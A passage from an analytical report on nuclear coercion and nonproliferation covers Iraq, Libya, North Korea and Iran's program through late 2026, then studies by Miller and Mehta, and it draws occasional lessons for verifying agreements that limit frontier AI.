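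Hussein's subordinates made things worse. In August 1995 he ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, but Iraqi officials went on behaving as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar summary. Foreign governments took this as a sign of hidden weapons. The Americans had suspected a similar problem among Taiwan's scientists and officers.

Hussein also had little to gain from honesty. The United States enforced no-fly zones over Iraq, occasionally bombed it, and made regime change official policy with the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998, according to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1*. A leader who expects his enemies to seek his removal whatever inspectors find has no strong reason to help the inspectors. In the earlier payoff model, a harsher penalty cannot change the decision of a leader who is as likely to be punished for complying as for hiding.

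Whether better proof of disarmament would have prevented the 2003 invasion of Iraq depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the scholarship into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and their possible links to terrorists. If so, convincing evidence might have saved Hussein, and other governments should learn to keep good records when they disarm. The other school holds that the war was meant to preserve and extend American dominance, including the spread of liberal democracy. In that case, evidence would have mattered much less, and a threatened government might well conclude that it needs nuclear weapons.

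The cheater's dilemma would probably be worse with AI. If a government secretly trained a prohibited model and later deleted it, inspectors couldn't be sure that every copy was gone, because someone could have saved the finished model on a few storage drives. A coalition could make confession easier by setting a limited penalty for violations that states report themselves. But this would also lower the expected penalty for cheating, so the reduction would have to be small enough that no state cheats with the plan of confessing later.

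### Why Libya gave up its program

On December 19, 2003, Gaddafi agreed to abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programs and his longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors confirm that he had. American soldiers had captured Hussein six days earlier. Vice President Dick Cheney called Libya's decision "one of the great by-products" of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), weigh this claim against the record of two decades of American pressure on Gaddafi.

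Force alone had failed in the 1980s. The Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Libya and bombed it in 1986, with very limited support from Europe. Gaddafi used the foreign threat to rally support at home. The air strikes did not stop Libyan terrorism and arguably provoked more of it, including the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, which killed 270 people.

Sanctions on Libya worked slowly. The country's oil industry ran largely on American technology, which American sanctions blocked, and a UN embargo from 1992 made substitutes hard to buy. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had gone to junkyards for old parts to recondition. Oil prices then recovered, and Libya's annual oil revenue roughly doubled from its 1998 low. Gaddafi was therefore not facing bankruptcy when he made his decision, but he still needed American companies to revive aging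 oil fields and develop new ones.

The secret talks weaken Cheney's argument most. In April 1999 Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie case, and the UN suspended its sanctions. American, British and Libyan officials began meeting in secret the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programs. The offer came almost four years before the invasion of Iraq, so fear of sharing Hussein's fate cannot explain why Libya was willing to bargain. The Clinton administration put the Lockerbie case first, partly because the victims' families insisted on it and partly because intelligence reports showed no urgent weapons threat.

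Libya kept buying nuclear technology during the talks. It received two advanced centrifuges in September 2000 and ordered 10,000 more. By early 2002 it had a bomb blueprint from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology. Gaddafi may have wanted more to trade, or a fallback in case the talks failed. In October 2003 the United States and its allies stopped the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Until then Libyan officials had spoken only in general terms about letting foreign experts in. The seizure showed them how much Western intelligence knew about their program, whereas Taiwan's leaders in the 1980s did not know theirs had been discovered. American and British teams were soon inspecting Libya's weapons sites.

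Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the threat of force contributed but was probably not the most important factor. They give more weight to the long sanctions, the step-by-step exchange of concessions, and Washington and London's limited demands. Gaddafi repeatedly asked for assurance that they wanted to change his policies and not his government, and this was one of the last obstacles to the deal. British officials persuaded the White House to keep John Bolton, a senior State Department official who favored regime change, off the negotiating team. Since force, sanctions and talks were all at work in 2003, no one can say exactly how much each contributed. The invasion of Iraq may have sped up a decision for which sanctions and talks had laid the groundwork.

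Gaddafi also had little to give up. Western intelligence estimated that Libya could build a warhead by 2007, but Braut-Hegghammer finds that its program never came close to building one. Scientists often failed to turn up for work, and technicians left expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared unstable electricity would ruin it. A government with productive AI laboratories would have far more to give up, so the terms that satisfied Libya would probably not satisfy it.

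### The fall of Gaddafi

In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces moved against an uprising, the UN Security Council authorized "all necessary means" to protect Libyan civilians. Two days later an American-led coalition began bombing his air defenses and armored columns. NATO then fought a seven-month campaign, which ended after rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

The intervening governments said they went to war to protect civilians, and they did not accuse Gaddafi of breaking the 2003 agreement. But *Lessons from Libya*, a Belfer Center policy brief, argues that NATO's main aim was to overthrow him. Whatever the motive, Gaddafi had sought a promise that the United States would drop its goal of regime change, and less than eight years later it was helping his enemies remove him. An AI agreement could leave a similar gap. Its members could promise never to attack a compliant state over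 AI, but they would hardly promise to ignore a massacre or an invasion, so a nervous government would notice that it could still be attacked for other reasons.

Braut-Hegghammer thinks other states would have been much more reluctant to bomb Libya in 2011 if it had possessed nuclear weapons. But her account of the program makes it doubtful that Gaddafi would have had any by then. After three decades his scientists had almost nothing to show, and if he had rejected the deal to give up the program, he would have stayed under American sanctions. It is therefore far from clear that keeping it would have saved him. This matters less to other leaders than the fact that he disarmed and was then overthrown.

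### What North Korea said and what it did

On March 22, 2011, three days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to make Libya disarm, and had then attacked it. In January 2016, two days after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, the state news agency, KCNA, wrote that Hussein and Gaddafi had been destroyed after losing or giving up their nuclear programs. It presented nuclear weapons as the best protection against the same fate.

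These statements show how the government wanted others to understand its policy. They are weaker evidence of why it adopted the policy, because North Korea had built its arsenal long before Libya's war. It went through its own bargain and breakdown first:

- In the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium program under international monitoring. The United States promised fuel oil, help with two power reactors, and formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons.
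- In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.
- In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, two months before the invasion of Iraq.
- It tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

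Libya's fate in 2011 came too late to have caused any of this. The invasion of Iraq also came after North Korea's decisive break, but American threats came before it. In January 2002 President Bush named North Korea, Iraq and Iran as an "axis of evil". Jentleson and Whytock report that an American strategy of December 2002 included the option of preemptive force, and that a classified appendix named North Korea among the strategy's main targets. In April 2003 the North Korean foreign ministry said the Iraq war showed that disarming through inspections invites a war instead of preventing one. The government had yet to decide how far to take its program, so Iraq is more likely than Libya to have influenced that decision.

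Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 brief treats the Agreed Framework as evidence that engagement contains such programs better than isolation does. The freeze kept North Korea from separating more plutonium for about eight years. But if the American accusation was right, North Korea was hiding a second program while other governments rewarded it for freezing the first. The record partly supports both hawks, who blame the breakdown on North Korean cheating, and critics of American policy, who point to late deliveries and growing hostility from Washington.

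North Korea also had a way to deter attack before it had a bomb. Its artillery could hit Seoul, and its army could start a second Korean War. Reiter quotes the American general Gary Luck on what would follow a strike like Israel's on Osirak: "they will be coming south." Gaddafi could not threaten anything comparable, so his overthrow is a poor guide to what would happen to North Korea if it gave up its nuclear weapons.

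North Korea's conduct after 2011 does not show a sudden change either. In February 2012, four months after Gaddafi's death, it agreed to suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile tests and enrichment at its main site in return for American food aid. Its leaders were apparently still willing to trade a pause for aid, as they had been in the 1990s. The deal collapsed after North Korea launched a rocket that April.

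Libya may have had more influence on the terms North Korea would accept for complete disarmament. In 2018 Bolton, by then President Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model", in which North Korea would hand over its program quickly and receive most of the rewards afterwards. A North Korean vice foreign minister, Kim Kye Gwan, answered that his country was neither Libya nor Iraq and threatened to cancel the planned summit with Trump. The summit took place that June, but North Korea kept its weapons. Even without the Libyan example, it had good reason to reject Bolton's sequence, since a state that gives up its arsenal first has little left to bargain with if the rewards don't come.

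## Iran under sanctions and air strikes

Since its secret nuclear sites came to light in 2002, Iran has faced UN sanctions, an oil embargo, sabotage, the killing of its scientists and two air campaigns. For most of that time IAEA inspectors counted its centrifuges and weighed its uranium, so we can follow its response to each of these more closely than we can Iraq's or North Korea's. The inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. In early December 2026 they still did not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

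Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are U-235. Power reactors typically need uranium that is 3 to 5 percent U-235, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. Reaching weapons grade means removing nearly all of the other 993 atoms, and enrichment to 60 percent already removes about 988 of them.

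| Date | Pressure applied | Centrifuges | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2003 | Exposure of secret sites, threat of referral to the UN Security Council | Small pilot plant, halted | About 1% | Negligible | Broader inspections accepted |
| June 2007 | Two rounds of UN sanctions | 3,000 | Under 5% | 100 kg | Declared sites only |
| Late 2013 | UN, US and EU sanctions, EU oil embargo | About 19,000 | 20% | About 5,000 kg | Declared sites only |
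| January 2016 to May 2019 | Sanctions eased in 2016, US sanctions restored in 2018 | About 6,100 | 3.67% | At most about 200 kg | Widest, including centrifuge workshops |
| April 2021 | US sanctions, killing of a scientist, sabotage | Rising, with more advanced models | 60% | About 3,000 kg | Declared plants, but not workshops |
| June 12, 2025 | IAEA finding of non-compliance | Over 20,000 | 60% | 9,875 kg, including 440.9 kg at 60% | Declared plants, but not workshops |
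| February 2026 | First air campaign, UN sanctions restored | Unknown | Unknown | Unverified | Undamaged sites only |
| November 2026 | Second air campaign, naval blockade, threats of more strikes | Unknown | Unknown | Unverified | Bushehr power plant only |

The 2007 figures are an Iranian minister's claim, and the June 2025 stockpile is an IAEA estimate.

### The secret sites and the first sanctions

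In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors later found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, which Iran blamed on contaminated imported equipment. According to CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts*, Iran agreed to halt enrichment in November 2003, after talks with Britain, France and Germany, and signed the Additional Protocol that December. The protocol gives inspectors access to more places and information. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had also abandoned a nuclear weapons program in 2003, and thought it did so mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure.

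In August 2005 Iran rejected a European offer that would have required it to give up making nuclear fuel, and in January 2006 it ended the halt and resumed work at Natanz. After the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council that February, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them in March 2007. Days later, Iran told the agency that it would no longer give early notice of new plants. The rule it rejected requires a state to share a plant's design as soon as it decides to build, while the older rule normally requires this only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to make the change on its own.

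In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, built under a mountain at a military base near Qom. Within days, Western leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching it for years. Iran told the IAEA it had wanted a backup plant because of threats of attack. In November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, again said the country built underground because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

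Fear of bombing explains why Iran built Fordow so deep underground, and it might explain the secrecy, since an attacker can't bomb a plant it doesn't know about. But Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. The plant is consistent with the spiral model, in which a state acts out of fear, but also with a state that wanted the option of a bomb. The threat of bombing at least gave Iran a reason to harden the plant, and the mountain above it later made Fordow one of the hardest targets in the country.

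Iran's enrichment program kept growing under sanctions. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in 2010. The Stuxnet worm destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around that time, and Iran replaced them. By late 2013 it had about six times as many centrifuges as in 2007.

### The 2015 deal and the American withdrawal

In January 2012 the European Union announced a ban on Iranian oil, and the United States pressed other buyers to cut their purchases. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on easing the sanctions through talks. An interim agreement that November froze much of Iran's nuclear program. In July 2015 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA.

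The deal limited Iran to about 6,100 installed centrifuges, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and limited enrichment to 3.67 percent for 15 years. It capped the stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium gas, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium. Iran also agreed to stop enriching at Fordow, redesign the Arak reactor so that it would produce little plutonium, and let inspectors monitor its uranium from mining onward and its centrifuges from manufacture onward. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

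In return, the Security Council agreed to end its earlier sanctions resolutions once the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps. The decision, whose text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also set the council's role to end ten years after the deal was adopted. A separate clause allowed any participant to restore the old sanctions if Iran seriously violated its commitments.

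President Trump withdrew from the deal on May 8, 2018. Critics had objected to its terms because the main limits would expire and it left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency verified Iran's commitments from January 2016 until May 8, 2019, a year after the withdrawal. During that year the United States restored its sanctions, and European governments failed to make up for the lost trade.

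In the earlier payoff model, q is the chance that a state is punished despite complying. Iran had now been punished this way, however likely its leaders had thought that was.

### From 3.67 to 60 percent

Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step in May 2019. In a chronology published by TRT World, Omer Ozgul, a former Turkish military attaché in Tehran, links each increase in enrichment to a hostile act. Iran raised enrichment to 4.5 percent after the American withdrawal. In November 2020 gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the father of the nuclear program, and within days parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent. In April 2021 sabotage cut the power at Natanz, and Iran responded by announcing that it would enrich to 60 percent. Ozgul attributes both attacks to Israel.

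The short gaps support Ozgul's reading. A law passed within days of a killing is hard to explain as routine planning, though officials may have had the measure ready. But talks on reviving the deal had opened in Vienna days before the Natanz sabotage, so Iran may also have wanted 60 percent uranium as something to trade. It then kept producing the uranium for four years, far longer than a response to the sabotage required.

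Inspectors' access shrank at the same time. On February 23, 2021, Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticized it, Iran removed the agency's remaining JCPOA cameras and monitoring equipment. The agency could still count the centrifuges installed at declared plants, but not the new ones leaving the workshops, and it says it will never be able to reconstruct a record of those. Much of what the agency does not know about Iran today therefore dates from before the air strikes.

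### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the inspection agreement that the NPT requires. The board cited years of poor cooperation over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would put more powerful centrifuges into Fordow and set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect the new plant the next day.

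Israel attacked on June 13, and the inspectors cancelled the visit. American aircraft joined the attack on June 22, and the fighting ended two days later. At the start of the war, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges at its three older enrichment plants. It had added 32.3 kilograms to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent in about four weeks.

From satellite images, the IAEA judged that the strikes had done the following damage:

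- At Natanz, they destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant and extensively damaged the underground enrichment halls.
- Fordow was likely to have suffered "very significant damage".
- At Isfahan, they damaged the plants that convert uranium into other forms, including an area for making uranium metal, which a bomb core requires.
- They hit buildings used to make or test centrifuge parts in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan.

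American officials claimed the strikes had set the program back by up to two years, according to TRT World. On the first day of the war, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency replied that Iran must report any move of nuclear material. Iran has not said what the measures were.

Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. Of the 223 members present, 221 voted in favor, according to Mehr News Agency's Arabic-language report *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي*. The law lets cooperation resume if conditions are met, including security for nuclear sites and scientists and recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium.

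### Inspectors return and leave again

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August 2025. In September, the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site, including those that had been bombed. European governments had already triggered the clause that restored the old UN sanctions, which the IAEA's board treats as back in force since September 28. Iran rejects this, arguing that the UN Security Council had already ended the old resolutions and that the council's 2015 resolution expired in October 2025.

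On November 20, 2025, the IAEA's board demanded an account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already called the agreement void and had done nothing to carry it out, so the resolution was probably not the cause.

Even so, Iran kept admitting inspectors to sites that had not been bombed. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that by February 27, 2026, they had visited all 13 undamaged nuclear facilities except one power plant in the early stages of construction. They had not visited any of the bombed facilities. Satellite images showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but the agency could not tell why.

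Iranian and American negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on February 26, with IAEA director general Rafael Grossi present as an adviser. Technical talks were due the following week. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped its inspections. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists new damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy-water plant near Arak and a wrecked structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor. Since then Iran has admitted inspectors only to Bushehr, in June and again in September.

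### The standoff in late 2026

A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not produce a settlement. The memorandum unraveled over control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The United States has since blockaded Iran's ports. In November, American forces struck Iranian air defenses while Tehran was reviewing Qatari proposals for new nuclear talks, as Ynetnews' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026) reported. Trump suggested that he would give Iran until the new year to accept a deal, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. The talks were still deadlocked on December 1.

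The IAEA's board demanded access again in June but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The board made the referral in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. In a joint statement (the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026), they argued that the board had already waited more than a year, that no technical or nuclear safety problem kept inspectors out, and that Iran's obligations were not negotiable.

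The agency sent its next report to its members on November 13. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran still said it had a "firm commitment" to resume them when conditions allowed. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

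Iran explained its objection more fully in a note published in *ایران* (2026) by IRIB News, the state broadcaster. It said that the United States sits on the agency's board and would learn what the inspectors found, and that nobody had guaranteed Washington would not use the information to choose targets. Iran also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its program. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the board that Iran would judge each inspection request separately, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* from Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Tehran.

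The fear is reasonable, since the United States and Israel have twice bombed sites that Iran had declared. But Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites between the two wars, when the danger of another attack was already plain. It refused access to the most important sites, where its enriched uranium had been. Iran could have done this to protect the uranium from bombing or to hide that it had moved it.

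Each side also wants the other to go first. Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports a joint statement by Russia, China and Iran that full inspections can resume only after the threats end and Iran receives "convincing guarantees" against new attacks. But Grossi has told Iran that it cannot make its cooperation depend on the removal of threats. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reports that Iran's enriched uranium and the inspectors' lack of access remain obstacles in the talks with Washington.

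### Damage to the program and loss of knowledge about it

The strikes almost certainly reduced Iran's nuclear capability. Iran cannot easily replace thousands of centrifuges, the halls that held them and the workshops that made their parts, and Iranian officials say the country is no longer enriching uranium. But the risk that Iran will build a bomb also depends on what survived, and a small remnant could be enough because most of the enrichment work is already done. Making weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes more than 80 times as much enrichment work as making it from uranium already enriched to 60 percent. On common estimates of what the advanced machines can do, a few hundred working centrifuges, a tiny fraction of the more than 20,000 Iran had before the war, could finish enriching its whole stock of 60 percent uranium within months.

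The 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of U-235, a little over ten times the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb. This is consistent with Grossi's warning that the stock could yield as many as ten bombs. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it before the war. They are supposed to check such material every month but have not done so for more than 17 months. The 440.9-kilogram figure is an estimate for June 13, 2025, and nobody outside Iran can confirm it is still right.

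Satellites can show a collapsed roof or a truck at a tunnel entrance, but not whether the uranium is still in the Isfahan tunnels, whether the strikes ruptured its containers, or whether Iran moved it under the "special measures" of June 2025. They are also poor at finding centrifuges in storage. Inspectors could answer some of these questions by weighing the containers and sampling their contents. They could not fully account for centrifuges made since 2021, because nobody was counting then, so even full access to every declared site would leave some doubt about hidden sites. Intelligence agencies may know more than the IAEA can publish, though the $20 million reward suggests that the US government also lacks some information.

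An attack on a forbidden AI project could cause the same problem. Bombing a data center would destroy many of its chips, but the owner could move the rest, and inspectors would no longer have a reliable count. To find out what was left, a coalition would have to give the owner a reason to let inspectors back in.

### The debate on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iran is still a member of the NPT. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If Iran left, its safeguards agreement would lapse and it would no longer owe the IAEA inspections under the treaty. But the restored Security Council resolutions, whose force Iran disputes, would still require it to give inspectors access.

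Support for leaving the NPT has grown with the attacks. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) dates a fast-track withdrawal bill to late March 2026, about a month into the second war. Mehr News Agency reports that lawmakers have registered at least ten such bills. One lawmaker told parliament that crowds who used to chant for their right to nuclear energy were now chanting for a nuclear warhead. In September, lawmakers submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

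On November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, said a review of NPT membership and defense doctrine was unavoidable. The assembly, which in March chose Mojtaba Khamenei to succeed his father, carries more weight than a group of hardline lawmakers. Al-Manar's *Iran’s Assembly of Experts Calls for NPT Withdrawal Review* (2026) reports that it also argued that concessions would not end American hostility.

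The government has nevertheless not withdrawn. The secretary of its Supreme National Security Council has said that withdrawal is possible but that no final decision has been made, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*. In July 2025 Mohammed Eslami, an Iranian political scientist who is not the nuclear chief of the same name, told TRT World that Iran would "definitely leave" if Israel and the United States escalated. They did, but nine months later Iran had not left. He also expected Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons to hold unless Khamenei, who has since died, changed it.

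Iran may be staying because the threat to leave is useful in negotiations, or because it fears that notice of withdrawal would bring another attack. It also has less to gain by leaving than it once did, because it already keeps inspectors away from its most sensitive sites.

### Two readings of the record

Supporters of pressure can point to two successes. Iran stopped enriching in 2003, shortly after its sites were exposed and American troops overthrew Iraq's government. It accepted tight limits in 2015, after sanctions had sharply reduced its oil income. Supporters can argue that talks failed when pressure was weak, and that the strikes of 2025 and 2026 destroyed capacity that diplomacy had left in place. Iran had announced a new plant the day before the first strikes, and its stock of 60 percent uranium was growing every month.

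Opponents can point out that Iran gave less notice of new plants after the 2007 sanctions, and enriched uranium to higher levels after the American withdrawal, the killing of Fakhrizadeh and the sabotage at Natanz. Both air campaigns ended ongoing inspections. Ghoncheh Tazmini, a Canadian-Iranian analyst quoted by TRT World, blames a breakdown of trust, and doubts that Iran has been offered any guarantee that another government could not overturn.

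The order of events alone does not prove that pressure caused the expansion. Iran began building Natanz in secret before the UN imposed any nuclear sanctions, and without sanctions it might have bought better equipment and expanded faster. Sanctions also do not fully explain the 2015 deal, because the terms had changed. In 2005 the Europeans wanted Iran to stop making nuclear fuel altogether, while the 2015 deal let it keep a small enrichment program. Sanctions probably made Iran more willing to bargain, but they did not get it to accept the original demand.

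The clearest evidence against a simple deterrence model comes from 2018 and 2019. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran even though it was complying with the nuclear deal, and Iran waited a year before it began to expand its nuclear program. Anyone who thinks Iran always meant to build a bomb has to explain why it waited. But Iran's behavior at the end of 2003 does not fit the spiral model well, because a frightened Iran cut back its program instead of speeding it up.

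It is too early to judge the air strikes by the same standard. Iraq's secret program after Osirak took years to grow, and outsiders learned its full size only after a war, so a lack of visible rebuilding in Iran is weak evidence that none is happening. Inspecting the uranium at Isfahan would be the most useful check. If inspectors found the containers still sealed in the tunnels, the strikes would have delayed the program at a lower risk than critics fear. If the containers were gone, Iran would have fewer centrifuges than before the war but would hold material for several bombs in a place no inspector has seen.

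## Statistical studies of nuclear coercion

The histories of Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Taiwan show how particular governments reacted to threats, but not how often threats work. All six countries had started nuclear work before anyone punished them, so these cases leave out any government that wanted a bomb but never began because it feared the penalty. Political scientists have tried to address this problem by studying many countries and decades together.

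### Why punished states are a misleading sample

The main obstacle is a selection effect. The states that suffer a penalty are those the threat failed to deter, so they are unusually determined or hard to hurt.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to build a bomb, and a powerful state threatens to impose sanctions on any that try. The threat deters 80 of them. The other 20 start programs and face sanctions, and 2 of those then give up. Anyone who looks only at the sanctioned states will conclude that sanctions succeed 10 percent of the time, although the threat and the sanctions together stopped 82 of the 100.

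A worse policy can even have a higher success rate. Suppose the threat is vague and deters only 40 of the same 100 governments. The 60 that go ahead now include many that can't bear the sanctions once they arrive, and 25 of these give up. Sanctions then seem to succeed 42 percent of the time, but the policy has stopped only 65 programs in total.

In practice nobody knows how many governments were tempted. If 60 of the 80 that stayed out in the first example never wanted a bomb, the threat stopped 22 of 40 tempted governments, or 55 percent. Defenders of threats could also use the selection effect to excuse any number of failures, by pointing to successes that nobody saw. The argument therefore needs evidence from countries that no one punished.

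### Miller on sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for that evidence in a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. The test relies on a change in American policy in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that committed the United States to sanctioning states that took certain steps toward nuclear weapons. Until then, a government could reasonably doubt that Washington would punish it.

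Miller asked whether countries that depended on the United States for their economy and security became less likely to pursue a bomb once the laws made the threat credible. Dependence could also discourage a bomb because an ally under American protection has less need of one. That was already true before the laws, so comparing the two periods helps separate the effect of the threat from the effect of protection.

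In a doctoral thesis from the same year, Miller found that dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the change, and that this largely explains the worldwide decline in new programs. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, written when the thesis was new, reports that nearly a dozen countries started programs between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple had done so since. The later programs were in countries with few American ties to lose.

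Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) also counts how often US sanctions ended nuclear programs that were already running. They ended 3 of 22, or about 14 percent. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002.

*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) collects four reviews of Miller's book, along with Miller's reply. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, compares sanctions to a rise in interest rates, which barely moves stock prices when it is announced if investors have already planned for it. A government that starts a nuclear program has usually planned for sanctions too, so sanctions change its mind only if they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan started their programs before the American sanctions laws and did not expect punishment. Sanctions can also be larger than a government expected, for instance when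 many countries join the United States in imposing them. Fuhrmann thinks this helps explain why Iraq backed down, and why Iran did for a time.

The reviewers mainly worry that other changes in the same decade might explain part of the apparent effect of American laws. One was the NPT, which came into force in 1970. Miller tested for the treaty's effect by including membership in the statistical model, and found that membership and dependence on the United States each reduced the odds of pursuing a bomb. Miller also points out that Libya, Pakistan, South Africa and South Korea all started programs between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force.

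Julia Macdonald raises the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agreed in the mid-1970s to restrict sales of nuclear technology. Miller replies that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program since the late 1970s, while several others have. Export limits would not obviously produce that pattern, because they should hinder America's opponents at least as much as its friends. This is a good answer, though another reviewer, Jayita Sarkar, notes that the United States often ignored the nuclear programs of countries whose help it needed, as it did with Pakistan during the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan.

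Macdonald's other criticism is harder to answer. Miller mostly infers what threatened governments believed from what they did, and concedes that more evidence from inside those governments would have improved the book. Taiwan, for example, may have believed the American threats and continued because it thought it could keep the work hidden. This matters a great deal for the question of hiding, because a country that responded to a threat by concealing its program, and was never found out, would appear in Miller's data as deterred.

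If Miller is right, threats have most of their effect before a program exists. A coalition that limited frontier AI would be too late for that in the United States and China, where companies already train the most advanced models, so the 14 percent figure is the closer parallel for those two countries. The more encouraging finding applies to governments that have not started a program, and mainly to those that depend on the coalition.

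### Mehta on rewards and punishments

*Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta 2020) studies the states that the threats Miller examines failed to deter or never reached. Its data cover every state that engaged in nuclear weapons activity and record the political, military and economic rewards that others offered, as well as economic and military punishments. Its time-series panel follows each state over the years, which allows comparison of periods when a state faced an offer or a penalty with periods when it did not.

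Mehta finds that these outside incentives make states more likely to reverse their programs, and that a change of leader and the state's relationship with the United States also matter. The Naval Postgraduate School's 2020 announcement of a talk on the book, *Delaying Doomsday*, adds that sanctions and rewards can be especially important when the threat of force remains.

This can be consistent with the 3 in 22, because Miller's figure covers only sanctions, while Mehta also counts rewards. The two together could succeed where sanctions alone fail. The studies also measure different things. A state can become much more likely to reverse and still probably continue, for instance if its chance of stopping in a given year rises from 2 percent to 6 percent.

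Cause and effect are hard to separate in these studies because governments don't give rewards at random. Negotiators tend to make their best offers when a deal already looks close, so some of the reversals that followed a reward might have happened without it. The claim about force has a similar problem. The United States rarely rules out force against an adversary's program, which leaves few cases for comparison.

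In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Andrew Coe argues that rewards should work under the same conditions as sanctions. He thinks rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both countries expected to receive them whether or not they stopped their nuclear weapons programs. Miller agrees that a larger offer, such as a stronger alliance, might have worked with Pakistan.

### Kreps and Fuhrmann on air strikes

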